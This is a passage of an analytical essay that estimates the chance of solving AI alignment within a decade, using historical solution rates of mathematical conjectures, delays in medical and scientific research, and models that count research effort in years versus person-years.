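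Sempere mentions adding "pseudo-counts" as a correction. One way to do this is to treat a new problem as if it had already gone unsolved for some number of years. With 98 imaginary years added, a new conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved in its first year, and one that has been open for a century has a 0.5% chance of being solved in the next year. If the plain rule fails, he plans to consider this change. He would choose the pseudo-counts that fit the first three years and check whether they also predict the totals after five and ten years.

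Differences in difficulty may also explain the conflict Lipton found between the constant rate and the Doomsday reasoning. He concluded that some factor must invalidate one or both. If problems differ in difficulty, the constant rate overstates the chance that old problems will be solved, whether or not we came across them at a random moment.

### Lists drawn up in advance

Several mathematicians have published lists of open problems without knowing which would be solved. These lists avoid part of the hindsight bias, because nobody can later drop a problem because it stayed unsolved. They are still not random samples, since the mathematicians usually chose problems they thought important.

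The table shows the data as of the end of 2025, before AI systems contributed to several actual and claimed solutions in 2026. The implied rate is the constant yearly chance of a problem being solved that would leave the observed share open. Figures in brackets also count problems that are partly solved or whose solution is disputed.

| List | Problems | Solved | Years | Implied rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
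| Hilbert, 1900 | 21 | 9 (15) | 125 | 0.4% (1.0%) |
| Landau, 1912 | 4 | 0 | 113 | 0% |
| Thurston, 1982 | 24 | 22 | 43 | 5.8% |
| Smale, 1998 | 18 | 3 (5) | 27 | 0.7% (1.2%) |
| Millennium Prize, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Simon, 2000 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 0.9% |

David Hilbert's list had 23 problems, but the table leaves out two that are too vague for anyone to say whether they are solved. In one of them, the last, Hilbert called for further development of a branch of mathematics that he thought his colleagues undervalued. Mathematicians agree that nine of the other 21 are solved. Max Dehn was the first to solve one of these nine, in 1900, the year Hilbert presented the list.

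Six more are partly solved or in dispute. Hilbert's first problem is whether there is an infinite set larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the existence of such a set can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics, and mathematicians still disagree about whether this is a solution. Even a problem accepted as solved can have two solution dates, depending on which version is counted. Josip Plemelj answered one version of the 21st problem in 1908, but Andrei Bolibrukh showed in 1989 that the answer to a stricter version is different.

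Steve Smale's list has two partly solved problems. One is a question in dynamics, and mathematicians have settled half of it. The other is to find a better model of how market prices adjust, which researchers have attempted in several papers.

For the Hilbert, Smale, Millennium and Simon lists combined, Bergal's half-life of 117 years predicts about 17 solutions, and the 1% rate from Hisano and Sornette predicts about 24. The actual number is 16 counting only full solutions, or 24 including partial and disputed ones. The two predictions therefore differ by about as much as the two counts, which depend on what qualifies as solved.

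Hilbert's list also provides a rough test of Bolton's objection, because the problems have stayed the same while the number of mathematicians has grown many times over. By the end of 1962, mathematicians had fully solved six of the 21 problems, or about 0.5% a year. They have since solved three of the remaining 15, or about 0.4% a year. If we include disputed solutions, the rate rises slightly instead, from 0.9% to 1.1%. Either way, the change is small compared with the growth in the number of mathematicians. Perhaps the remaining problems were harder, which roughly offset the extra mathematicians and better tools, but the list is too short to confirm that.

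The Millennium list is too short to be much of a test by itself. With only one solution, the data are compatible with any rate from well below 0.1% to more than 3% a year. The count may soon rise to two, which would imply a rate of 1.3% a year over 26 years. In November 2026, two groups that work on proof-checking software certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The official count is still one because the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

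The agreement between the four lists is also less impressive than it looks, because they overlap. Four of Smale's problems are also Millennium problems, and one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, is part of Hilbert's eighth problem. Even separate problems are not independent, since a new method or more researchers can help with many of them at once. A comment on Sempere's experiment, *“all conjectures” is a pretty natural reference class*, compares following a list of conjectures to drawing once, rather than many times, from the possible solution rates. A long list is therefore weaker evidence about the next century than its length suggests.

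The other two lists in the table give very different rates. Edmund Landau's four problems are all about prime numbers, and all are still open after more than a century. If each problem had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance that all four would still be open would be only about 1%. William Thurston's 24 questions were about three-dimensional spaces, a subject in which he had just introduced powerful new ideas, and mathematicians have answered all but two.

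Notebooks kept by mathematicians also suggest that many specialised problems are solved fairly quickly. Group theorists have collected open problems in the Kourovka Notebook since 1965. Its editors say that more than three-quarters of the problems in the first issue now have solutions, which implies that an average of at least 2.3% of the remaining problems were solved each year.

The Scottish Book is an older collection in which mathematicians who met at a café in Lwów wrote down 193 problems between 1935 and 1941. They solved some almost at once, but others took decades. Per Enflo solved one in 1972 that Stanisław Mazur had entered in 1936. The entries are too uneven for the share solved to mean much, but the book includes the quickly answered questions that lists of famous conjectures leave out.

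The range of 0.6% to 1% a year therefore fits problems that leading mathematicians single out as landmarks. Questions in an active specialty can be solved at several times that rate, while a few famous ones have seen little progress. In using these records to judge the difficulty of alignment, whether alignment resembles Hilbert's problems or Thurston's matters much more than which of the two published rates is correct.

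## How long have problems in science and engineering taken?

Problems in science and engineering have taken from less than a year to more than two centuries to solve. No one has calculated a yearly rate of solution for them, like the 0.6% to 1% for famous conjectures, because no comparable list of problems exists. The best substitute comes from medicine, where successful treatments typically took two or three decades and most promising ideas never succeeded.

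### Why science has no comparable list

Unlike conjectures, scientific questions often have no clear start or end date. Many nineteenth-century physicists tried to work out how the Earth moves through the ether, a substance they thought carried light. Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity did not require an ether, so physicists dropped the question without answering it. A historian could count it as solved in 1905, count it as never solved, or leave it out.

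Other questions are too broad to finish answering. *Open problems in ageing science* (2025) lists "Why do we age?" alongside a question about how many diseases of ageing come from citrate trapped in one part of the cell. The 20 most studied problems each had 2,196 to 10,808 related articles, and the 20 least studied each had 1 to 36. These counts show how much attention each problem has received, but nobody can say how many more articles it would take to explain why we age.

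People who need problems with checkable answers therefore tend to avoid experimental science. All 82 open problems in *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection for testing AI systems, come from mathematics and theoretical physics. The collection favours questions whose answers others can check fairly objectively, for example by inspecting the decisive steps of a proof or repeating a calculation.

The nearest thing to Hilbert's list for science as a whole is a set of 125 unanswered questions that the journal *Science* published in July 2005. According to Boing Boing (2005), the editors chose questions that scientists had a good chance of answering within 25 years, or at least knew how to approach. That period ends in 2030, but many of the questions will be hard to mark as solved. One is how much new technologies will lower the cost of reading DNA, and the answer changes every year. Another is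 why humans have so few genes, which arose only because geneticists had settled how many there were. They had expected about 100,000 and found about 25,000. Colin Norman, one of the editors, told VOA that this discovery had raised a whole series of new questions.

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many of the 125 questions now have answers. In 2021, Shanghai Jiao Tong University sponsored a successor to the list. The introduction to Levine (2021), *125 Questions*, says that scientists had solved only some of the 2005 puzzles, but gives no numbers. Even a careful count would cover only questions that the 2005 editors had already judged to be within reach.

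Discoveries also don't always answer the questions people were asking. *What is the question?* compares the top open problems in the life sciences in 1997 with a 2015 list of the biggest discoveries of the previous 25 years. The 1997 problems include the origin of life and predicting protein folding. The discoveries include a cloned sheep and stem cells made from skin. Both fit loosely under the fourth 1997 problem, "Topics in developmental and behavioral biology", but nobody could ever declare that problem solved.

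### What medical researchers have measured

Medicine has better records, because journals, patent offices and regulators date many of the steps between a discovery and its use. In a 2008 paper in *Science*, quoted at length in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues selected treatments that at least one study with more than 1,000 citations had claimed were effective. For each treatment, they worked back from the earliest such study, published between 1990 and 2004, to the first publication or patent describing how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it.

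The median delay was 24 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years. Measured from the first description of any treatment in the same wider class, the median was 27 years. However, delays were longer for treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or reduced, with a median of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed implausibly large benefits for it.

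*The clinical trials puzzle* gives a similar total for drugs that act on particular proteins. On average, 16 years passed between the discovery of a protein and the first clinical trial of a drug aimed at it, and another six before the first approval.

The most quoted figure for the delay in medical research is 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers and found that three gave this average but measured different parts of the process. One of the three added up results from separate studies of different stages. One stage took 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range changes the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23. The review concluded that studies almost never measured the same thing, so their results could not be validly combined.

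The end date can affect the measured time even more than the start date. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, followed seven medical advances from when a treatment or policy was defined clearly enough to test until it was widely introduced in the United Kingdom. Most took between 18 and 49 years. For smoking, they counted 26 years from the first evidence of harm to a ban on television advertising, but 54 years to a wider advertising ban.

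All of these studies started from things that succeeded. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) instead started from 367 treatments that researchers had tested in animals. Those that were approved took a median of 10 years from the first animal study to approval. But only 5% of treatments with at least ten years of history had been approved, too few to calculate a median time to approval for the whole group. In 49 cases, the first published animal study came after the first human one.

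A rough version of the calculation used for conjectures gives an approval rate of about 0.2% a year, as regulators approved 14 of the 367 treatments in 6,736 years of combined observation. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite an earlier study of 101 very promising claims published between 1979 and 1983. Five of these had led to a licensed treatment by 2003, which is also about 0.2% a year.

This rate of 0.2% a year is well below the rate for famous conjectures, but the two measure different things. A conjecture counts as settled if someone disproves it, while a drug that fails its trials never counts as a success, even though researchers have learned whether it works. The medical rate would imply a half-life of more than 300 years, but most of these treatments will never work. It also describes the prospects of only one proposed solution, and both a disease and alignment may have many.

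A crisis can greatly shorten the last stages. In June 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how research might lead to a vaccine in 17 months instead of 17 years. British regulators authorised the first of the new messenger-RNA vaccines that December, about eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence. But the vaccine depended on a chemical modification of RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had described in 2005, 15 years earlier.

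### Five problems with two durations each

The measured durations of well-known problems outside medicine depend just as much on the choice of dates. The table gives a conventional duration and another defensible one for each of five problems.

| Problem | Conventional dates | Years | Other dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude at sea | Prize in 1714 to sea trial in 1762 | 48 | Proposal to use a clock in 1530 to sea trial in 1762 | 232 |
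| Protein structure prediction | Anfinsen's lecture in 1972 to AlphaFold 2 in 2020 | 48 | First prediction contest in 1994 to AlphaFold 2 in 2020 | 26 |
| Gravitational waves | Prediction in 1916 to detection in 2015 | 99 | Prediction in 1916 to indirect evidence in 1979 | 63 |
| Higgs boson | Prediction in 1964 to discovery in 2012 | 48 | Approval of the collider in 1994 to discovery in 2012 | 18 |
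| Controlled fusion | Early research programme in 1951 to energy gain in 2022 | 71 | Early research programme in 1951 to electricity for a grid | 75 so far |

Three of the conventional durations are exactly 48 years. This is a coincidence, like the 17 years found in all three medical studies, and changing any of the dates would remove it.

Sailors can find their longitude by comparing local time with the time at home, since each hour of difference corresponds to 15 degrees. In 1530, the mathematician Gemma Frisius suggested taking a clock to sea for this purpose, but no clock of his day was accurate enough. In 1714, the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree, which allowed a clock to be wrong by up to two minutes after a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison spent decades on the problem before he built a large watch with a fast-moving balance and a device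 that corrected for temperature. It was about five seconds out when it reached Jamaica in January 1762.

Even with a numerical target, people disagreed about whether Harrison had succeeded. The judges suspected he had been lucky, ordered a second voyage and wanted evidence that other watchmakers could copy the design. Harrison received his last large payment in 1773, which was 59 years after Parliament offered the prize. By then, navigators could also find their longitude from the Moon's position, using tables that the Astronomer Royal began publishing in the 1760s.

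Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists wanted to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence determines the shape. In 2005, *Science* noted that a protein folds in tens of microseconds, while calculating the result took 30 years of computer time.

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein shapes in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, then score the predictions from 0 to 100. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experimental result. For the hardest proteins, the winner's median score rose from about 40 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The AI company DeepMind had trained the 2020 winner, AlphaFold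 2, on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had contributed to a public database over half a century.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how it folds into that shape. It was also much less useful for proteins that switch between shapes or have no fixed shape. One of the 125 questions in *Science* was "Can we predict how proteins will fold?", and the answer is still partly no if "how" means the folding process.

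Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time, in 1916. Physicists argued until the late 1950s about whether the waves carry energy. In 1969, Joseph Weber announced detections that other groups could not reproduce. By 1979, Joseph Taylor and colleagues had shown that two orbiting stars were losing energy at the rate Einstein's theory predicted. LIGO, a pair of American observatories that can measure changes in length much smaller than the width of a proton, made the first direct detection in 2015. Rainer Weiss had analysed the basic design in 1972, so the engineering alone took 43 years. It cost about $1.1 billion.

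Peter Higgs and others predicted the particle now called the Higgs boson in 1964. Their theory did not specify its mass, so physicists had to search a wide range of masses with larger and larger machines. *Science* reported in 2005 that scientists expected to find it with the Large Hadron Collider, due to start in 2007. The collider started a year late and broke down within days, but two teams announced the discovery in July 2012. Both teams' results met the usual standard in particle physics, which requires a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one like it only about once in 3.5 million tries.

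Controlled fusion is still an unsolved problem by most people's standards. *Science* joked in 2005 that it had been 35 years away for about 50 years. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules back. A later shot, in 2025, produced 8.6 megajoules. These results meet the facility's own definition of success, but the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and no fusion plant supplies electricity. ITER, a much larger machine under construction in France, is due to begin experiments with its full fuel mixture in 2039, according to the schedule its managers announced in 2024.

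### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

Biologists have attempted something like interpretability with the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner proposed studying the worm in 1963. In 1986, John White, Brenner and two colleagues published a map of its 302 neurons and their roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, which they traced by hand through electron microscope images of thin slices. The map combined several worms and had some gaps that others later filled, but it was the first nearly complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system.

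The diagram was useful almost immediately. Martin Chalfie and colleagues had early access to it. By 1985 they had used it, along with a laser that killed individual cells, to work out which neurons make the worm back away when touched. In 2017, another group used the wiring to predict that a neuron with no known role helps control movement. When they killed the neuron, the worm's movement changed as predicted.

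Predicting the worm's behaviour in general has been much harder. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or, in most cases, whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. It also leaves out chemical signals between neurons that share no synapse. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some signals bypass the synapses. They also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

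BAAIWorm, a simulation published in 2024, has 136 detailed model neurons in a virtual body that zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. But its creators adjusted the strengths of the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from living worms. The simulation therefore shows that a network with this wiring can behave like a worm, but not that anyone could have predicted the behaviour from the wiring.

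Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the general problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They built pairs of artificial networks with the same wiring but let the neurons' properties differ, then trained one network in each pair to reproduce the other's activity. Knowing the wiring often did little to narrow down the activity, but recording from a small share of the neurons could be enough to predict the rest. This suggests that the worm's wiring diagram may be more useful combined with recordings than it has been alone.

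Mapping the worm's wiring took 23 years from Brenner's proposal, and in the 40 years since, no one has found a general way to use it to predict behaviour. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage, since they already know the strength of every connection in a network and can record or change any part of it. Lacking this information and access delayed biologists for decades. But interpretability researchers study systems with billions of connections, and as with the worm, a complete diagram can fall well short of an explanation.

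### What the solved cases have in common

All four solved problems in the table needed a new instrument or method, such as a better watch, a larger collider or a learning algorithm. The people working on them also had ways to check progress that rivals largely accepted, such as the half-degree target for longitude and the CASP scores. Worm researchers have no equivalent because they have not agreed which behaviours a model must predict, or how accurately. Money also helped, especially with LIGO and the Large Hadron Collider, which no small group could have built.

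New instruments, government money and an agreed measure of progress don't guarantee success. Fusion researchers have had all three since the 1950s, when John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, to produce more energy than it loses. They have improved enormously by that measure but still have no power plant. We also don't know how many forgotten problems had the same advantages and remained unsolved, so we can't tell how much those advantages raise the odds of success.

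For the same reason, we can't estimate a rate from hand-picked cases. If we count fusion as open, the conventional dates in the table give four solutions in 318 years of combined waiting, or 1.3% a year. That is close to the rate for conjectures, but only because of which problems the table includes. Adding ten unsolved problems that have each been open for 75 years would reduce it to 0.4%, and such problems are easy to find. The steam engine and the Apollo programme, which are often compared to alignment, have the same weakness, since people remember them largely because they worked.

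## Should difficulty be counted in years or in work done?

Work done is the better measure in principle, because years pass whether or not anyone is working on a problem. Making steam engines safe took more years than reaching the Moon but far less labour, so a forecaster who counted only years would call it the harder problem.

Historians know when people solved old problems but rarely how much work went into them, so converting years into effort takes assumptions. These assumptions matter a great deal for alignment, because the number of researchers has been doubling every three or four years. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is about 10% or about 60%, depending on how we read the same conjecture data.

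### A problem that takes an unknown amount of work

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in 2014, while studying how to choose between problems when nobody knows even roughly how hard they are. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, researchers make no useful progress on a problem of difficulty D until they have used D units of resources, at which point they solve it completely. Because the forecaster doesn't know D, the estimated chance of success still rises gradually with effort.

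The model is for cases of extreme uncertainty. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, should have more than a 30% chance of containing the problem's difficulty.

The simplest way to express this uncertainty is to choose a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. On a logarithmic scale, the whole range has a width of log(y/x), and researchers who have spent z have covered log(z/x) of it. The chance that they have succeeded by then is therefore

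P(success by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose D is between 100 and one million person-years, and is equally likely to fall in each of the four factors of ten in that range, so each has a 25% chance of containing it. Each doubling of the work done then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it is from 100 to 200 person-years or from 500,000 to one million. This is what people mean when they say research has logarithmic returns.

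Now suppose researchers have spent 5,000 person-years without success. The formula gave them a 42% chance of succeeding by this point, so the forecaster rules out that part of the range and scales up the remaining 58%. The chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 7.5% to 13%. A shorter calculation gives the same answer:

log(2) / log(1,000,000 / 5,000) = 0.13.

The lower limit no longer matters, so the forecaster needs only the effort already spent, z, and an upper limit, y. One more person-year of work has a 1/(z ln(y/z)) chance of solving the problem, or about one in 26,500.

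The upper limit is a guess, but a bad guess would change the results only moderately. The chance of success in the next doubling would be 23% with a limit of 100,000 person-years and 9% with a limit of ten million. A firm limit makes the estimates unreliable near the end of the range, because the model gives the last doubling a 100% chance of success.

### What happens without an upper limit

The Pareto distribution avoids this certainty. Cotton-Barratt credits the idea of using it to Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley. *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person. Fallenstein and Mennen wanted to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work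 remained, a moment they compared to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway.

One argument for the Pareto distribution concerns units. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should make the same forecast whether they measure effort in hours or in years, and only a power law allows this. Once researchers have spent z without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is then

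α / z,

where α is a constant that is larger for easier kinds of problem. Adding up these small chances as effort rises from z to w gives α ln(w/z), so the chance that the problem is still open at w is

e^(−α ln(w/z)) = (z/w)^α.

Doubling the total work therefore has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of solving the problem, whether the starting point is 5,000 person-years or five million. That chance is 50% if α is 1 and 29% if α is 0.5. In the example with 5,000 person-years spent and a limit of one million, the log-uniform model gives almost the same answer as a Pareto distribution with α = 0.19.

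Fallenstein and Mennen also justify the Pareto form by supposing that a problem has a constant but unknown chance of being solved. The estimated chance then falls as work continues without success, just as it does for a list that mixes easy and hard problems.

MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced the work, quotes its conclusion that a Pareto distribution should lead people to emphasize short-term plans more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. Suppose a problem has been open for 25 years and a forecaster's median for the remaining wait is 75 years. A bell curve with that median and a standard deviation of 25 years gives less than a 1% chance of a solution in the next ten years, while a Pareto distribution in calendar time with the same median and α = 0.5 gives a 15% chance.

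Ignorance alone does not determine α. Cotton-Barratt hoped that someone could estimate it from a broad class of problems that people have solved.

### When the model goes wrong

The most serious limitation, which Cotton-Barratt states himself, is that a problem may be impossible, whereas a Pareto distribution assumes that enough work will eventually solve it. We can allow for this by assigning some probability to the problem being impossible. If the forecaster in the example had started with a 20% chance of impossibility, that chance would have risen to 30% after 5,000 unsuccessful person-years. The next doubling of work would then have a 9% chance of succeeding instead of 13%. The more work people do without success, the more the forecast depends on this initial guess, which we can't estimate from a list of solved problems.

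The model also fails when researchers know something about the work involved. A new drug has to go through trials however quickly chemists find it, so its total difficulty can't be below the cost of the trials. Other problems have a slow but reliable solution, which sets a maximum difficulty. Experts can also often tell that they are nowhere near success. The formula gives another $100 a small chance of completing a fusion reactor today, though nobody thinks it might.

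Partial progress is also hard to include in the model. Researchers may split a problem into ten parts, solve nine, and then find that the last part contains nearly all the difficulty. The model also works only if people would recognise a solution if they had one, which is doubtful for alignment.

### Turning the conjecture data into effort

The studies of famous conjectures give the chance that an open conjecture is solved in a given year. To convert this into a chance per doubling of effort, suppose that the yearly chance is a constant λ for each conjecture, and that the number of mathematicians has long grown at a constant rate g.

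1. With steady exponential growth, the total work ever done in mathematics also grows at the rate g. Over t years it increases by a factor of E = e^(gt).
2. A conjecture stays open for those t years with probability e^(−λt).
3. Since t = ln(E)/g, the same probability is e^(−(λ/g) ln E), or E^(−λ/g).

The result is a Pareto law with α = λ/g. With Hisano and Sornette's values, λ = 0.01 and g = 0.02, α is 0.5. Effort then doubles every 35 years, and a conjecture has a 29% chance of being solved in that time.

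The 2% is uncertain because it measures growth in the number of conjectures on a list, and the number of mathematicians may have grown faster. The effective number of researchers across all fields in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. The table shows how the answer depends on how fast the number of mathematicians grew and on which of the two conjecture studies we use. The last column gives the chance of success within ten years in a field whose total effort grows by 21% a year.

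| Chance of solution in a year | Growth of workforce | α | Chance per doubling | Ten years at 21% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2% | 0.50 | 29% | 61% |
| 0.59% | 2% | 0.30 | 19% | 43% |
| 1.0% | 4.3% | 0.23 | 15% | 36% |
| 0.59% | 4.3% | 0.14 | 9% | 23% |

The conversion also counts all the mathematics done before the conjecture existed. This makes some sense, since Wiles needed tools that other people had developed for other purposes. But if we count only the work done since the conjecture was posed, the chance of a solution per doubling is no longer constant. A young problem has little work behind it, so the total doubles quickly. With a 1% annual chance of a solution and 2% annual growth in work, the total for a ten-year-old problem doubles in about 8 years, and the chance of a solution in that time is 8%. The chance per doubling is 15% for a 25-year-old problem and 27% for a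 century-old one.

### Does each doubling of effort achieve the same amount?

People who compare causes for charitable funding have used the conjecture data to argue that research has roughly logarithmic returns. Mathematicians solve a roughly constant share of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, so each doubling of effort seems to produce about the same amount of progress.

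The data support part of this. Under the Pareto law, each doubling solves the same share of the remaining problems, so it solves fewer than the one before. With α = 0.5, one doubling solves 29% of the original problems, two solve 50% and three solve 65%. If returns were strictly logarithmic, each doubling would solve the same number of problems, so three would solve 88% and four would solve more than 100%, which is impossible. The two laws give similar results only while most of the problems remain open.

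In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt makes a similar claim about whole fields. If a field contains many unrelated problems of very different difficulty, researchers tend to solve the easy ones first, and total progress rises with the logarithm of the resources spent. Exponentially growing resources then produce steady progress. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow this pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly constant while spending has grown exponentially.

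This rule for whole fields doesn't fit famous conjectures very well. It predicts about the same number of proofs in every twenty-year period, but the list by Kang and colleagues has more in each period than in the one before. This doesn't contradict the diminishing returns for a single conjecture, because mathematicians keep posing new conjectures. A growing profession can solve more problems each year while the chance of solving any particular problem stays the same.

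The rule may also be wrong for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to its square root in new ones. If alignment resembled those new fields, a 21% increase in researchers would mean 10% more first-rate contributors, and progress would speed up over time. But Cotton-Barratt warns that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

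The argument about charitable causes also claims that problems differ less in tractability than people think. Tractability here means the share of a problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. If 10% is typical, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, before anyone could expect to solve 10% of it. Few solvable problems seem that hard. Most problems should therefore fall within a hundredfold range, so calling one cause 100 times less tractable than another is a very strong claim.

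The lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance fit within this range. If the workforce grew by 2% a year, the full solutions to Hilbert's problems imply a 13% chance per doubling, and the solutions to Thurston's imply 87%, about seven times as high. But mathematicians choose problems for such lists partly because they think someone might solve them. All four of Landau's problems are still open, so his list puts no lower limit on tractability.

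Critics have objected that the argument assumes its conclusion. It assumes that returns are logarithmic, which already implies that tractability can't vary much. That assumption, they say, only expresses ignorance and fails once people understand a problem. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, it was clear that raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might achieve a great deal. Another objection is that people may have neglected a problem because nobody knows how to start on it. Very little effort goes into teleportation, for example, and doubling that effort would probably make no difference.

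Critics also doubt that doubling the work done always gives a reasonable chance of solving a problem. A school student who has spent 100 hours on a hard mathematical problem may already have tried everything she knows, so her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours could be well below 1%. A research field has better prospects, because its members can learn new methods and recruit people who know different ones. How much better its prospects are depends on whether the recruits bring new ideas or repeat the same attempts.

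### What this implies for a fast-growing field

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and other non-technical questions. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025.

These rough estimates come from a list of about 70 organisations. They leave out many academics and Chinese research groups, and they include work on security and model testing as well as alignment. About 120 of the technical staff belonged to groups that mainly study interpretability. Assuming steady 21% growth, the technical workforce had done about 3,600 person-years of work by the end of 2025. With another year of growth and some allowance for people missing from the list, 5,000 is a reasonable round number for late 2026.

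At the calendar rate of 1% a year, alignment has about a 10% chance of being solved in the next ten years, however many people work on it. The effort reading gives a very different answer. If total effort grows by 21% a year, it will be 6.7 times as large in ten years. With α = 0.5, the chance of a solution is then about 9% a year and

1 − 6.7^(−0.5) = 0.61

over the decade. Growth of 25% a year would raise this to 67%. Both answers start from the same records of conjectures and differ only in whether the doubling time for mathematics, 35 years, matters.

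### A more cautious way to count work

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a way to count research effort without relying on a single historical rate. The report is about when people will develop AGI, but its method could apply to other research problems.

He starts with the chance that AGI arrives in the first year of serious research, which he calls the first-trial probability. It affects the results more than any other input. If it is 1/N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year, with his preferred settings, is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule in effect sets N to 2, but here a forecaster who expects ambitious research to take a long time can choose a larger N.

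Davidson uses four reference classes to choose N:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggest a value from 1/300 to 1/50. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years.
- Technologies that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest less than 1/130.
- Technologies that scientific fields are trying to build now suggest less than 1/100, because a higher value would predict implausibly many breakthroughs.
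- Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170.

The last figure comes from AI Impacts and is the yearly chance implied by Bergal's half-life of 117 years. Davidson considers the data on conjectures better than the data for any other class, but he calls conjectures the least informative class because he doubts that proving one is much like developing AGI. In his method, the chance starts at 1/170 and falls with each failure, so a solution becomes 50% likely only after 169 years.

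His central estimate is 1/300, within a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. Counting from 1956, AI researchers had gone 64 years without developing AGI by the end of 2020, which makes the chance of AGI in the following 16 years

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%.

Epoch AI, in its guide to the report, appears to confuse this result with the first-trial probability. It gives his best guess for that probability as 4%, but the probability is about 0.3%.

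Davidson then repeats the calculation with each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, in place of each calendar year. He bases this on an economic model of research,

dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes later progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, A eventually rises in proportion to total research effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in effort then improves the technology by the same percentage, and he assumes that each such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

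A field that grows at a constant rate has the same number of these trials every year, so for an ordinary field the change makes no difference. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as ordinary growth and estimates that AI research has grown by about 11%. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years without success count as 159 and the next 16 count as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

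40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%.

Fast growth makes each year count for 2.5, but it less than doubles the estimate because it also makes past failures count for more. If ordinary growth were 8.6% a year, the result would be only 5.1%. Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible has a modest effect. In the calendar version, an initial 20% chance would have grown to 23% by 2020 and reduced the estimate from 4.2% to 3.2%.

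We can apply the same method to alignment, using the conjecture figure of 1/170, a start in 2001 and constant growth of 21% a year. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is then 5% if we count calendar years and 14% if we count researcher-years. These figures are much closer together than 10% and 61%, partly because the method uses a lower yearly rate and a higher figure for ordinary growth, and partly because it counts all the unsuccessful work so far as evidence that the problem is hard.

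### Why the data can't settle it

We can't tell from the records of conjectures whether time or effort matters, because in mathematics both have increased together. If the workforce always grows by 2% a year, assuming a constant chance of a solution per year gives the same predictions as assuming a constant chance per doubling of the workforce. The predictions differ only for a field that grows at a different rate, and alignment has grown about ten times as fast. Applying the conjecture data to alignment therefore means extrapolating well beyond them.

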